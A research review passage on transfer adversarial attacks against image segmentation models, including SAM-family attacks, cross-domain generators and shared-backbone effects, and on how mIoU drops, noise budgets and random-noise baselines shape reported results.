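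SegTrans, by Song and colleagues, targets the models' reliance on context. At each step, it makes five copies of the image, divides each into 16 cells and blacks out all but a random patch in each cell. It computes the noise from these copies, so the noise has to work on fragments with most of their surroundings missing. The table shows the loss of mIoU on Pascal VOC at 8/255, with FCN as the surrogate. MobileNet is a small backbone meant for phones, and EBAD is an earlier attack that uses several surrogates at once.

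| Attack | FCN with ResNet-50 → DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 (clean 75.6) | FCN with MobileNet → PSPNet with ResNet-50 (clean 71.5) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.9 | 23.7 |
| Momentum attack | 51.1 | 37.1 |
| EBAD | 49.9 | 38.7 |
| SegTrans | 62.6 | 43.1 |

Song and colleagues report these losses as percentages and call them "attack success rates". A rate of 62.6% here means that the score fell by 62.6 points, not that the attack worked on 62.6% of images. SegTrans took about half a second per image on their hardware, so speed is hardly a reason to prefer a generator for a test of a few thousand images.

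Part of SegTrans's lead comes from stronger noise. The budget limits the largest change to a pixel value but not the average change, and some attacks use much more of it than others. Song and colleagues measured the noise with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the noise gets stronger. It was about 37.7 decibels for PGD and 30.6 for SegTrans. For 8-bit images, that means typical changes of about 3.3 and 7.5 steps out of the permitted 8, so SegTrans pushed nearly every pixel close to the limit. The momentum attack's typical change was about 6.3 steps.

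Strong noise alone isn't enough for an attack to transfer, since random noise lowered the target's score by only 2.5 points in one control. It isn't always necessary either, since EBAD's noise was as faint as PGD's but lowered DeepLabv3+'s score by 12 points more. Using several surrogates apparently improves transfer without making the noise more visible. Comparisons at equal ε therefore favour attacks that use the full perturbation budget, and a fairer comparison would also match the average strength of the noise.

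### How much depends on a shared encoder?

Song and colleagues tested every pairing of four segmentation designs and three backbones, and found that transfer depends much more on the backbone than on the head. In one series of attacks on Pascal VOC, the surrogate was DeepLabv3+ with a MobileNet backbone. PSPNet with the same backbone but a different head lost 58 of its 67 points, while DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone lost only 25 of its 76. When the surrogate and target had different backbones, the loss on Pascal VOC ranged from about 25 to 64 points.

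How well an attack transfers depends on the surrogate's backbone but not much on its head. Song and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate makes little difference, but in their results against DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101, attacks made on the four surrogates with a ResNet-50 lowered the score by 58 to 63 points, while attacks made on the four with a MobileNet lowered it by 25 to 38. The results of Jia and colleagues fit this pattern. Their PGD noise, made on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50, reduced DeepLabv3 with the same backbone to 5.1 mIoU but reduced PSPNet with a ResNet-101 only to 36.9.

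Attacks don't always transfer between models with the same backbone design. All four of Zhang and colleagues' instance segmentation models used a ResNet-50, but the iterative attacks transferred poorly between them. This may be partly because the attacks ran for few iterations. Training may also have changed the backbones in different ways, so that they no longer produced similar features.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) studied this in classifiers and in systems that answer questions about pictures. Two ResNet-50 classifiers of identical design had almost no weaknesses in common when one had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images to become more robust. The researchers computed seven attacks on each classifier, with a budget of 4/255, and tested them on the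 other. Attacks computed on the ordinary model caused errors on at most 2.2% of images in the robust one, and those computed on the robust model caused errors on at most 6.4% in the ordinary one.

Another experiment compared question-answering systems that differed only in their visual encoder. Each system also had a language model and a small network connecting it to the encoder. Noise computed with CLIP, a widely used encoder, caused errors at most 0.6% of the time in systems with adversarially trained encoders. Noise transferred between three adversarially trained encoders caused errors 6% to 12% of the time. The best of these transferred attacks were almost as successful as white-box attacks on the same systems, which succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time.

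The three robust encoders are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they share its design and starting weights. Noise made on CLIP still failed against them, presumably because adversarial training had changed which details they respond to. Ordinary fine-tuning probably changes an encoder less, so shared starting weights could still explain why noise transfers so easily between segmentation models with the same backbone. None of these studies compared segmentation models whose backbones had the same design but separately trained starting weights.

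Wang and colleagues also tested "purifiers", which clean an image before a classifier processes it. Noise computed through one purifier caused errors on 80.4% of images on average across eight other purifiers and the bare classifier. The classifier was the same throughout, but the attack's success also depended on the purifier used to compute the noise. Noise computed through a simple averaging filter caused errors only 7.4% of the time behind DiffPure, a much stronger purifier.

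They also argue that strong noise at large budgets can damage an image enough to confuse almost any model, even if the models share no particular weakness. On three unseen classifiers, the best of the seven attacks caused errors on 71.9% of images at 16/255 but on only 14.3% at 4/255. The segmentation results above used 8/255, and it is uncertain how much of the transfer would survive at half that budget. Song and colleagues report an average loss of more than 48 points for SegTrans at 4/255, which suggests that transfer between closely related segmentation models doesn't depend on a large budget.

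### Attacks on the Segment Anything family

Foundation models are large general models, often openly available, that others adapt to their own tasks, which makes them obvious surrogates for attackers. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines an object that a user marks with a point or a box, rather than assigning labels from a fixed list. SAM 2 extends this to video, and SAM 3 also accepts short phrases such as "yellow bus" and outlines every matching object.

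*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) presents AdvPCS, the strongest attack on SAM 3 so far. AdvPCS produces a universal perturbation with a budget of 10/255. SAM 3 has a detector that estimates the probability that the requested object is in the picture, and AdvPCS trains the perturbation to push that estimate down towards 1%. To make the perturbation work for many requests, AdvPCS trains it on the prompts that are hardest to attack. For example, a language model rewords each text prompt, and the attack picks the wording that produces the highest estimate.

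For still images, Zhou and colleagues trained the noise on 1,500 frames from SA-CO, a dataset that pairs objects with phrases. With text prompts, mIoU on SA-CO images fell from 87.5 to 0.07 for SAM 3, from 72.7 to 0.6 for the updated SAM 3.1, and from 75.1 to 11.2 for EfficientSAM3, a smaller model distilled from the SAM series.

Box prompts were harder to attack, probably because a box already shows where the object is. On images from YouTube-VOS, a dataset the attack wasn't trained on, SAM 3's score with a box prompt still fell from 88.2 to 4.2, but EfficientSAM3's fell only from 71.0 to 59.4. On video, SAM 3 kept a score of 25 to 41 with box prompts, depending on the dataset. Using more point prompts also helped, raising SAM 3's score under attack on YouTube-VOS videos from 6.3 with one point to 20.8 with five.

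The figures for SAM 3 are white-box results, since the attackers had its weights. They show that one pattern can work on new images, prompts and datasets, but not that it works on a new model. Zhou and colleagues also tested noise made for one of the three models on the others and report "notable cross-model transferability". However, the three models are closely related, and the group warns that AdvPCS may not work on SAM, SAM 2 or conventional segmentation models, because it targets how SAM 3 decides whether an object is present.

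In 2023, He and colleagues saw an attack transfer between models of the same generation. Noise computed on the smallest version of the original SAM also made its two larger versions miss the object. They showed this only as a preliminary example, with a noise budget of 12/255.

Attacks have done much worse across model generations. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five existing attacks on SAM and SAM 2 with a perturbation budget of 10/255. One of them, the universal attack DarkSAM, caused a relative drop of 98% in SAM's score but only 22% in SAM 2's, averaged over two video datasets. The paper's description leaves unclear whether the noise was made on SAM and reused on SAM 2, or whether the attack was rerun on SAM 2. If it was rerun, the result is even less encouraging for attackers, because the attack did poorly even with access to SAM 2's weights.

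The group gives two main reasons. SAM 2 reuses the user's prompt from the first frame throughout the video, and it stores features from earlier frames in a memory. When the researchers attacked a single frame in the middle of a video, the memory of the clean frames before it largely preserved the outline. Disturbing the earlier frames as well did noticeably more damage. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because still images have no earlier frames, and three versions of SAM 2 still had average scores of 39 to 43 on them with point prompts under UAP-SAM2, which the group built to target SAM 2's encoder and memory. The researchers suspect that SAM 2's newer design and more varied training data also make it more robust.

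Attack methods seem to carry over to a new generation of models better than noise already trained on an older one. When Zhou and colleagues adapted UAP-SAM2 to SAM 3 and trained new noise, it reduced the model's average score on images from 81.7 to 11.6, compared with 2.5 for AdvPCS. An attacker needs the new model's weights to train this noise, and Meta has published the weights for all three generations of SAM.

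## Do they work when the target's domain is unknown?

An attacker who doesn't know the target's domain has to train on other images and labels, and hope that the resulting noise still works on the target. In published tests it usually does, though it causes less damage than within a single domain. In most of these tests, however, the surrogate and the target may have started from the same pre-trained weights or learned from the same images, which an attacker couldn't count on with a truly unknown system.

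### GenSeg across three datasets

Zhang and colleagues trained GenSeg generators on Pascal VOC, Cityscapes and ADE20K, and tested each one on models trained on the other two datasets. The budget was again 8/255. The table gives the loss in mIoU points, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Generator trained on | Target model | Target trained on Pascal VOC | Target trained on Cityscapes | Target trained on ADE20K |
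|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | PSPNet | – | 23.3 (29.9%) | 13.1 (31.8%) |
| Pascal VOC | DeepLabv3 | – | 26.1 (33.0%) | 14.4 (33.9%) |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet | 21.9 (28.5%) | – | 11.7 (28.4%) |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabv3 | 27.3 (35.8%) | – | 12.5 (29.4%) |
| ADE20K | PSPNet | 34.4 (44.9%) | 35.6 (45.7%) | – |
| ADE20K | DeepLabv3 | 29.7 (39.0%) | 33.8 (42.7%) | – |

On Pascal VOC, a generator trained on that dataset lowered the same two models' scores by about 53 points. Generators trained on the other two domains therefore had 41% to 64% of that effect. Zhang and colleagues accept that changing the domain weakens GenSeg, writing of its losses that "none of these attacks are domain-agnostic", but they also say that it doesn't rely too heavily on the source domain.

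The test changes the domain but not the type of backbone, since both targets use a ResNet-50, the same design as GenSeg's frozen encoder. The domains are also fairly similar. All three datasets consist of ordinary photographs and have labels for cars, buses, bicycles and people. The generator trained on ADE20K, the broadest of the three datasets, did the most damage.

The comparison includes no rival attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that iterative attacks can't work in an unknown domain because the surrogate's classes don't match the target's and the attacker has no correct masks. This argument holds only for attacks that need labels. Other researchers have had considerable success in unknown domains with iterative attacks that push an image's features away from their original values, which requires no labels. It is therefore unclear whether GenSeg still outperforms iterative attacks when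 the target's domain is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks across both tasks and datasets. They trained a generator on Cityscapes with panoptic labels, then used it to attack semantic and instance segmentation models trained on other datasets. In relative terms, mIoU fell by 16.0% to 26.3% for the semantic models, and AP fell by 18.3% to 23.9% for the instance models.

These results are weaker than those in the table. This is odd for the semantic models, because panoptic and semantic labels give GenSeg practically the same training signal on Cityscapes. DeepLabv3's score on Pascal VOC fell by 27.3 points with the generator trained on semantic labels, but by only 16.7 with the one trained on panoptic labels. Either GenSeg's strength varies a lot between training runs, or the two set-ups differed in some other way. If training runs vary that much, many of the differences in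 the table could be due to chance.

### An attack that never saw a mask

Jeong and colleagues trained their generators using ImageNet photographs and an image classifier, without any segmentation masks or segmentation models. With a budget of 10/255, the earlier attack they built on still lowered mIoU on Cityscapes from 76.2 to 23.9 for DeepLabV3+ and from 71.9 to 25.6 for SegFormer. The same generator lowered the average score of two object detectors from 61.7 to 24.7.

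The attack can work on segmentation models because its loss contains nothing specific to classification. It only disturbs middle-layer features, and if a segmentation model relies on similar features, the model's head receives poor information about every pixel. If the target was pre-trained on ImageNet, that may also have helped, because the attacker trained on the same images.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) illustrates the advantage of attacking features rather than one task's output. The researchers added a classification layer and a segmentation layer to DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. Attacks on the classification output changed the predicted class but left the segmentation outlines almost intact. Attacks on the segmentation output failed to change the classification in three of six examples. Attacks on the encoder's features damaged both tasks.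 Six examples are only an illustration, but they suggest that an attack on one task won't reliably affect another just because they share an encoder. The noise must also disturb features that both tasks use.

The exact loss seems to matter little for segmentation. Jeong and colleagues tested six generative attacks on the two Cityscapes models, and each left an average mIoU between 22.9 and 25.8. The relativistic attack of Naseer and colleagues was the weakest of the six against classifiers but did the most damage to the segmentation models. Judging by their signal-to-noise ratios, all six attacks typically changed pixels by about 9 to 10 steps out of the permitted 10, so nearly every pixel was close to the limit.

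In relative terms, the average score fell by 67%, compared with 30% to 46% for GenSeg's attacks on Cityscapes models from other domains. The two results aren't directly comparable, for several reasons:

- The budgets differ. At GenSeg's budget of 8/255, the attack tested by Jeong and colleagues left 32.4 mIoU, a relative drop of 56%.
- The targets differ. GenSeg attacked PSPNet and DeepLabv3, which may be easier or harder to disturb than DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer.
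- The ImageNet generator learned from 1.2 million photographs, while even ADE20K, the largest of GenSeg's three datasets, has only somewhat more than 20,000.

So the higher figure doesn't prove that ImageNet is a better source than a segmentation dataset, or that GenSeg's masks are useless. To test either claim, someone would have to run both attacks on the same models with the same budget.

### Changing the images but not the model

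Research on unknown domains began with classifiers. The attack by Naseer and colleagues was much less effective when the surrogate was ChexNet, an X-ray network, than when it was an ImageNet model. With a perturbation budget of 10, a generator trained against ChexNet on paintings changed ResNet-50's label for 31.5% of photographs. A generator trained on X-rays changed 22.0%, and random noise changed 18.1%.

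ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, but the attack did no better on an ImageNet classifier with the same design. The generator trained on X-rays fooled that classifier 20.5% of the time, compared with 17.1% for random noise. Sharing a design apparently helped little when the two networks had been trained on different images.

*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an attack on the original Segment Anything Model (SAM) still works on images from a different dataset. The attack is a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern added to every image, with a budget of 10/255. The researchers trained the pattern to make SAM treat the object as background and the background as an object, and concentrated its changes in fine texture. They made each pattern from 100 images of one dataset and tested it on 2,000 images from each of four datasets. The table gives SAM's mIoU when the user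 marks the object with a point; SA-1B is the dataset on which Meta trained SAM.

| Noise made from | ADE20K | COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.4 | 62.8 | 50.7 | 77.2 |
| ADE20K | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| COCO | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Cityscapes | 10.5 | 22.2 | 0.1 | 22.1 |
| SA-1B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset has little effect. That holds for three of the four datasets, but noise made from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, left SAM with a score of 22 on COCO, compared with 1 for noise made from COCO. Box prompts also made SAM harder to attack. With a box, noise made from Cityscapes left it with a score of 26 on COCO, compared with 79 on clean images.

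DarkSAM adds one fixed noise pattern to pictures the attacker hasn't seen. This is a strict test because the pattern can't adapt to each image, but it is easy in another respect because the attacker has SAM's weights and trains the noise on the same model it will attack. The paper calls this setting "quasi-black-box".

### Attacking models fine-tuned from SAM

A company might download SAM, fine-tune it on private data and keep the result secret. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the public version is enough to attack such a model. The attacker knows the model came from SAM but doesn't know its task or training data, and has no access to the fine-tuned model.

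Developers who adapt SAM typically fine-tune its image encoder and train a new mask decoder. The UMI-GRAT attack therefore targets the encoder. It is iterative, starts from a universal pattern, and works in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker trains the universal pattern on 20,000 natural images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B. The training favours a pattern that already disturbs SAM on most images and can be adapted to a new image in a few more steps. The attacker does this once, before having any image from the target's domain.

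The second stage starts when the attacker has an image to alter, such as a CT scan. One step adapts the pattern by moving the scan's average features towards those of natural images. Ten further steps use gradients from the public SAM to push the attacked scan's features away from those of the clean scan.

Those gradients are slightly wrong for the target, because fine-tuning has changed its encoder. Suppose that block i of the encoder computes fᵢ in SAM and fᵢ + hᵢ in the fine-tuned model. By the chain rule, the two gradients are:

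on the target: ∇L · Π(∇fᵢ + ∇hᵢ)

on SAM: ∇L · Π ∇fᵢ

The attacker can compute only the gradient on SAM. Small differences in each block multiply, so the two gradients may point in quite different directions. Xia and colleagues' remedy is to add random variation during the attack, so that the noise doesn't depend on SAM's exact gradient. With dᵢ for the difference between attacked and clean features after block i, and εᵢ for random noise, the attack maximises:

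‖ dₘ + (1/(m − 1)) · Σ εᵢ · dᵢ ‖

Here m is the last block, and the sum runs over the earlier ones. Noise that works under many such variations is more likely to work on an encoder that has changed in an unknown way.

Xia and colleagues tested models fine-tuned for three tasks: outlining organs in CT scans, finding shadows, and finding camouflaged objects such as animals. Every attack had a budget of 10 and used SAM as the surrogate. The Dice score, like IoU, measures overlap, and the structure score compares the predicted object's shape with the true one.

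| Task and score | No attack | Momentum attack | Strongest rival | UMI-GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans: Dice, % (higher is better) | 81.9 | 40.8 | 25.7 | 5.2 |
| Shadows: error rate, % (lower is better) | 1.4 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 12.5 |
| Camouflage, COD10K: structure score (higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.366 | 0.360 |
| Camouflage, CAMO: structure score (higher is better) | 0.847 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.329 |

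The result on CT scans is striking because scans look nothing like the photographs Meta trained SAM on. The ordinary momentum attack alone halved the Dice score, to 40.8. Adding only the random variation to this attack lowered the score to 6.3, while adding only the universal pattern lowered it to 37.5, so most of UMI-GRAT's further gain came from the random variation. On natural photographs of camouflaged objects, all the attacks worked about equally well. Shadow detection was much more resistant, with an error rate of 12.5% even under UMI-GRAT. Combining UMI-GRAT with another attack raised the error rate to 34.0%, but the same combination was weaker on CT scans.

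The attacker did not know the targets' tasks or datasets, but most of each target's encoder was probably identical to SAM's public one. The medical model's encoder had been adapted with LoRA, and the other two with adapters. Both techniques add a small number of trainable weights and normally leave the original ones unchanged. The attack was therefore close to a white-box attack on the shared part of the encoder. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) criticises earlier attacks built on universal patterns because they depend heavily on source data and have limited transfer to downstream models.

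### What the attacker still had

These experiments all leave something about the target unknown, but never the same thing.

| Attack | Unknown when the attacker made or trained it | Available, or possibly shared |
|---|---|---|
| GenSeg across datasets | The target's images, classes and weights | The image under attack; the backbone's design; possibly pre-training |
| ImageNet generator tested by Jeong and colleagues | Street scenes, masks and the target's design | The image under attack; probably ImageNet pre-training |
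| DarkSAM | The user's images and prompts | SAM's weights |
| UMI-GRAT | The private task, its data and the new decoder | The image under attack; SAM's encoder weights |

"Unknown domain" means that the domain was unknown during training. The generator still receives the target's image during the attack. When GenSeg's Pascal VOC generator attacks a Cityscapes model, for example, it receives a street scene and shapes the noise to fit it. Access to the image is realistic for someone who wants to alter a particular picture, who must have it anyway. But anyone who can collect a few thousand such pictures can also train a generator on them, since feature attacks need no labels.

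Shared pre-training is harder to rule out, because it remains even when models are later trained on different datasets. Even ChexNet may have shared some pre-training with its targets, since medical networks are commonly pre-trained on ImageNet. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues, who attacked SAM 2, wrote that it was still unclear how well such noise transfers to other segmentation frameworks. Testing on those frameworks would remove the advantage that UMI-GRAT gets from attacking models related to its source model.

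### Does shared pre-training explain the transfer?

*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* found that universal noise made from natural images fools medical classifiers built by transfer learning, and it attributes the weakness to transfer learning. Testing that explanation requires comparing otherwise similar models with and without the shared pre-training.

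Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for classifiers in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, abnormalities in chest X-rays, and cancer in tissue slides. Some networks started from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. The researchers then attacked each kind with noise made using networks of the same kind and of the other kind, at a budget equivalent to about 2.5/255.

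The performance measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. A score below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy images as more diseased than diseased ones. In this table, the surrogate and target have different designs, but all the models were trained on the same medical images.

| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
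|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On retina images, attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target were both pre-trained. A pre-trained target's score fell from 0.94 to 0.24 with a pre-trained surrogate, but only to 0.86 with a surrogate trained from random weights, so the target's own pre-training doesn't explain the larger drop. Identical starting weights can't explain it either, because the two models had different designs. Bortsova and colleagues think the networks keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet and so end up with similar boundaries between classes.

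The effect was smaller on chest X-rays and slightly reversed on tissue slides. The benefit of pre-training showed the same pattern, with ImageNet weights improving accuracy most on retina images, less on X-rays and not at all on tissue. A network that gains nothing from ImageNet presumably keeps little of what it learned there. This suggests that shared pre-training helps attacks on segmentation models most when it also improves those models' accuracy.

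Another of their experiments comes closer to attacking a private system. They trained the targets on a small set of medical images and the surrogates on a larger set with no patients in common. On retina images, when the target and surrogate had different designs, the pre-trained target's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.45, while the randomly initialised target's barely moved, from 0.61 to 0.60. The tissue result is more informative because the randomly initialised target had more accuracy to lose, yet it fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. These attacks had almost no effect when the attacker had neither the target's data nor a shared starting point.

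This is the best controlled evidence on the question, but it covers only classifiers and a small budget. The attacker also knew the task and had the same kind of images. More of the attacks might have transferred with a larger budget or a modern generative method. Transfer would probably have been harder if the task or image type had differed.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied what else an attacker needs to know once the backbone is public. They fine-tuned 352 classifiers from 21 pre-trained backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets from the same backbone. They also tested a simple "backbone attack", which uses the public weights to push the image's features away from their original values, without knowledge of the target's task.

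The backbone attack was more effective than attacks using almost any of the surrogates that the researchers had fine-tuned to imitate the target, and it came close to white-box attacks. In a separate test with one backbone, knowing the backbone's weights was at least as useful on average as knowing every detail of how the developer had fine-tuned the target. The backbone attack also beat a black-box attack that sends trial images to the target, but the black-box attack had only 10 trials per image. Such attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000, according to the paper.

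All of these pairs shared a backbone, so the study can't measure how much transfer would remain without a shared backbone. Attacks from imitation models worked very well when the developer had trained only the target's last layers, and much less well when the developer had retrained all its weights. Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack worked in both cases. UMI-GRAT attacked models whose developers had changed the encoder only through small additions, which is probably closer to training only the last layers. Neither study attacked a segmentation model whose developer had retrained the whole encoder.

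## What does a fall in the segmentation score measure?

Zhang and colleagues judged that relative drops of 23% to 47% could endanger deployed models. Very different failures can produce such a drop. A street-scene model with 19 classes loses about a third of its score if it stops recognising six of them and labels the rest as well as before. It can lose just as much if it finds every object but outlines them all badly. The size of the drop also depends on the researchers' choices, including the formula.

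### Points and percentages

Besides the drop in points and the relative drop, researchers use the ratio of the attacked score to the clean one:

Q = attacked mIoU / clean mIoU = 1 − relative drop

*Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt, 2020) uses the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score because models start from different clean scores. *FSPGD* (2025), which presents an iterative attack, uses the difference in points as its overall measure of transfer.

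On a single target, all three measures rank attacks in the same order. They can disagree when the targets differ. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) gives Cityscapes scores for ten models under a standard PGD attack computed on an FCN model. Four of them are enough to show the disagreement:

| Target model | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
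|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN (the surrogate itself) | 72.3 | 2.0 | 70.3 | 97.3% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | 80.2 | 8.1 | 72.1 | 89.9% |
| SegFormer | 76.5 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.6% |
| SETR | 78.1 | 42.1 | 36.0 | 46.1% |

The attack was computed using only FCN, but it lowered DeepLabv3's score by more points because FCN's score was lower to begin with. As a share of its original score, FCN lost more, as expected.

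In GenSeg's tests on unknown domains, the absolute and relative drops also rank the datasets differently. With the generator trained on Pascal VOC, PSPNet lost more points on Cityscapes than on ADE20K (23.3 against 13.1), but its relative drop was slightly larger on ADE20K, where it started from only about 41 points.

Relative drops are usually better for comparing targets, but they are a poor guide to whether a damaged model is still usable. The remaining score is a better guide, though it too needs a reference point, such as the score of a program that ignores the image and labels every pixel as background. About 74% of the pixels in Pascal VOC's validation images are background, so this program would have an IoU of 74% for that class and zero for the other 20, giving an mIoU of 3.5%.

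Percentages for different kinds of segmentation don't measure the same thing either, because panoptic quality counts a predicted segment as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5. In an image with a single object, a fall in IoU from 0.95 to 0.55 lowers panoptic quality by 0.40, and a further fall to 0.49 lowers it by 0.55, to zero. So an attack that slightly worsens many segments with an IoU just above 0.5 can cause a large drop in panoptic quality and a small one in mIoU.

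### How far the budget decides the result

Jeong and colleagues tested the attack they built on at six budgets, averaging the scores of two Cityscapes models.

| Budget, in steps | Share of the full range | mIoU | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 74.1 | – |
| 2 | 0.8% | 69.3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 55.6 | 24.9% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 41.9 | 43.4% |
| 8 | 3.1% | 32.4 | 56.3% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 24.8 | 66.6% |
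| 16 | 6.3% | 10.8 | 85.4% |

With the same generator and targets, the attack looks harmless at one end of the table and severe at the other. Many of the differences between methods are small by comparison. Raising the budget from 8 to 10, both commonly used values, lowers the models' scores by 7.6 points, while Jeong and colleagues' improvements to the attack lower them by 1.4 points at a budget of 10.

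The researchers trained the generator for a budget of 10 and changed only the limit during testing. A generator trained for a budget of 2 or 4 might do more damage at that budget than the table shows.

Segmentation models also began to fail at fainter noise than classifiers did. At a budget of 4, the same attack lowered the accuracy of classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft from 90.9% to 87.4%, a relative drop of only 4%. A classifier makes one decision per image, often with a wide margin, while a segmentation model labels hundreds of thousands of pixels, many of which lie near the edges of objects and are probably close to changing label.

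Papers differ on how visible the noise is at each level. He and colleagues call a budget of 8/255 "visually invisible". Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, also describe the noise in their example images at that budget as invisible. *Enhancing Robustness of Indoor Robotic Navigation with Free-Space Segmentation Models* (2024), which tests models that help robots find clear floor, limits the budget to 0.01 because higher values "can significantly alter the input image". If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such code, that is about 2.5/255, and only the table's budget of 2 is within that limit.

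Image-quality measures suggest that the noise is substantial at a budget of 10. Structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and is 1 for identical images, ranged from 0.74 to 0.78 for the six generative attacks that Jeong and colleagues tested. LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network computes from each image and is 0 for identical images, ranged from 0.43 to 0.49. LPIPS may overstate the difference a person would see, since most of these attacks are designed to disturb such features.

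If an attack can change each pixel by up to 16 steps, it can make one pixel 16 steps brighter and its neighbour 16 steps darker, which adds a difference of 32 steps between them. This could go unnoticed in leaves or gravel but would probably be visible in a clear sky. Because visibility depends on the image as well as the limit, only a test with viewers could establish whether an attack is visible.

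### How much damage would plain noise do?

Any noise makes an image harder to label. To know how much of a drop in the segmentation score is due to the attack's design, researchers have to compare it with the drop caused by random noise of the same strength.

Klingner and colleagues made this comparison on Cityscapes. They added Gaussian noise to some images and attacked others with FGSM, a one-step white-box attack, matching the two by root-mean-square strength. The table gives the relative drop in mIoU for a small model trained to estimate depth as well as label pixels. Its mIoU on clean images was 67.4.

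| Strength of the noise, in steps | Gaussian noise | FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 40.1% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 | 38.6% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 72.0% | 85.5% |

When the noise is faint, nearly all the damage comes from the attack's design. At a strength of 8, random noise alone causes a drop more than half as large as the attack's, and at 16 the two are close. (The first row is a purely numerical result. An ordinary 8-bit image stores whole steps, so saving the attacked picture would round a change of a quarter step away.)

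The published transfer results are harder to interpret because random noise can cause a similar drop. GenSeg's attacks from other domains caused relative drops of 30% to 46% on Cityscapes models at a budget of 8/255, and Gaussian noise of strength 8 caused a drop of 39% on the model in the table. This comparison is biased against GenSeg, though, because Klingner and colleagues fixed the noise's average strength, not its maximum, so about a third of the Gaussian changes exceeded 8 steps. Their model was also small and may have been unusually sensitive. In the control by Song and colleagues, random noise lowered a different model's score by only 2.5 points.

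So the effect of plain noise can range from trivial to most of the reported drop, depending on the target. Each study needs its own baseline because a figure from one model can't be applied to another. In the main text of the GenSeg paper, Zhang and colleagues use Gaussian noise to train the generator but don't report how the noise alone affects the targets. Jeong and colleagues compare their attack with other attacks in their main text but don't include a random-noise baseline either.

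Random noise may also be too easy a baseline, because it has no structure and a network's early layers can average much of it out. Procedural noise would be a harder baseline. It is a regular pattern computed from a formula, like the artificial clouds and wood grain in computer graphics, and it needs no surrogate or training. If it lowered the segmentation score nearly as much as a trained generator did at the same budget, the generator would have learned little about segmentation models beyond their weakness to repeated texture.

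Blur is especially relevant to GenSeg because its projection blurs the generator's output before applying the limit. A generator that returned the image unchanged would therefore still produce a slightly blurred picture, with every pixel within the limit. Running the attack with such a generator would be an easy way to measure how much the blur contributes to the fall in score. Klingner and colleagues tested salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, but not blur or procedural noise.

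### Small objects in a large average

Suppose a dataset contains two images with people. In the first, a person close to the camera covers 10,000 pixels and the model finds 9,500 of them. In the second, a distant person covers 100 pixels and the model finds none. It mistakes nothing else for a person. The usual score adds up the pixels over all images before dividing:

pooled IoU = 9,500 / 10,100 = 94%

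The alternative is to compute the IoU for each image and then take the average:

image-wise IoU = (95% + 0%) / 2 = 47.5%

The model missed one of the two people, but the pooled score would hardly change if the distant person weren't there at all.

Halmosi and colleagues found that this matters a great deal under attack. They ran ten white-box attacks, each with a budget of 8/255, and kept the most damaging result for every image. Their targets included adversarially trained models, which are supposed to withstand such attacks. Two of these, SEA-AT-Tiny and a PSPNet, illustrate the problem on Pascal VOC. SEA-AT-Tiny uses a modern backbone that was already robust before segmentation training, while the PSPNet was trained on images attacked with SegPGD.

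| Model | Pooled mIoU, clean | Pooled mIoU, attacked | Image-wise mIoU, clean | Image-wise mIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-AT-Tiny | 72.1 | 32.8 | 74.1 | 13.2 |
| PSPNet with SegPGD training | 23.3 | 5.9 | 36.1 | 13.3 |

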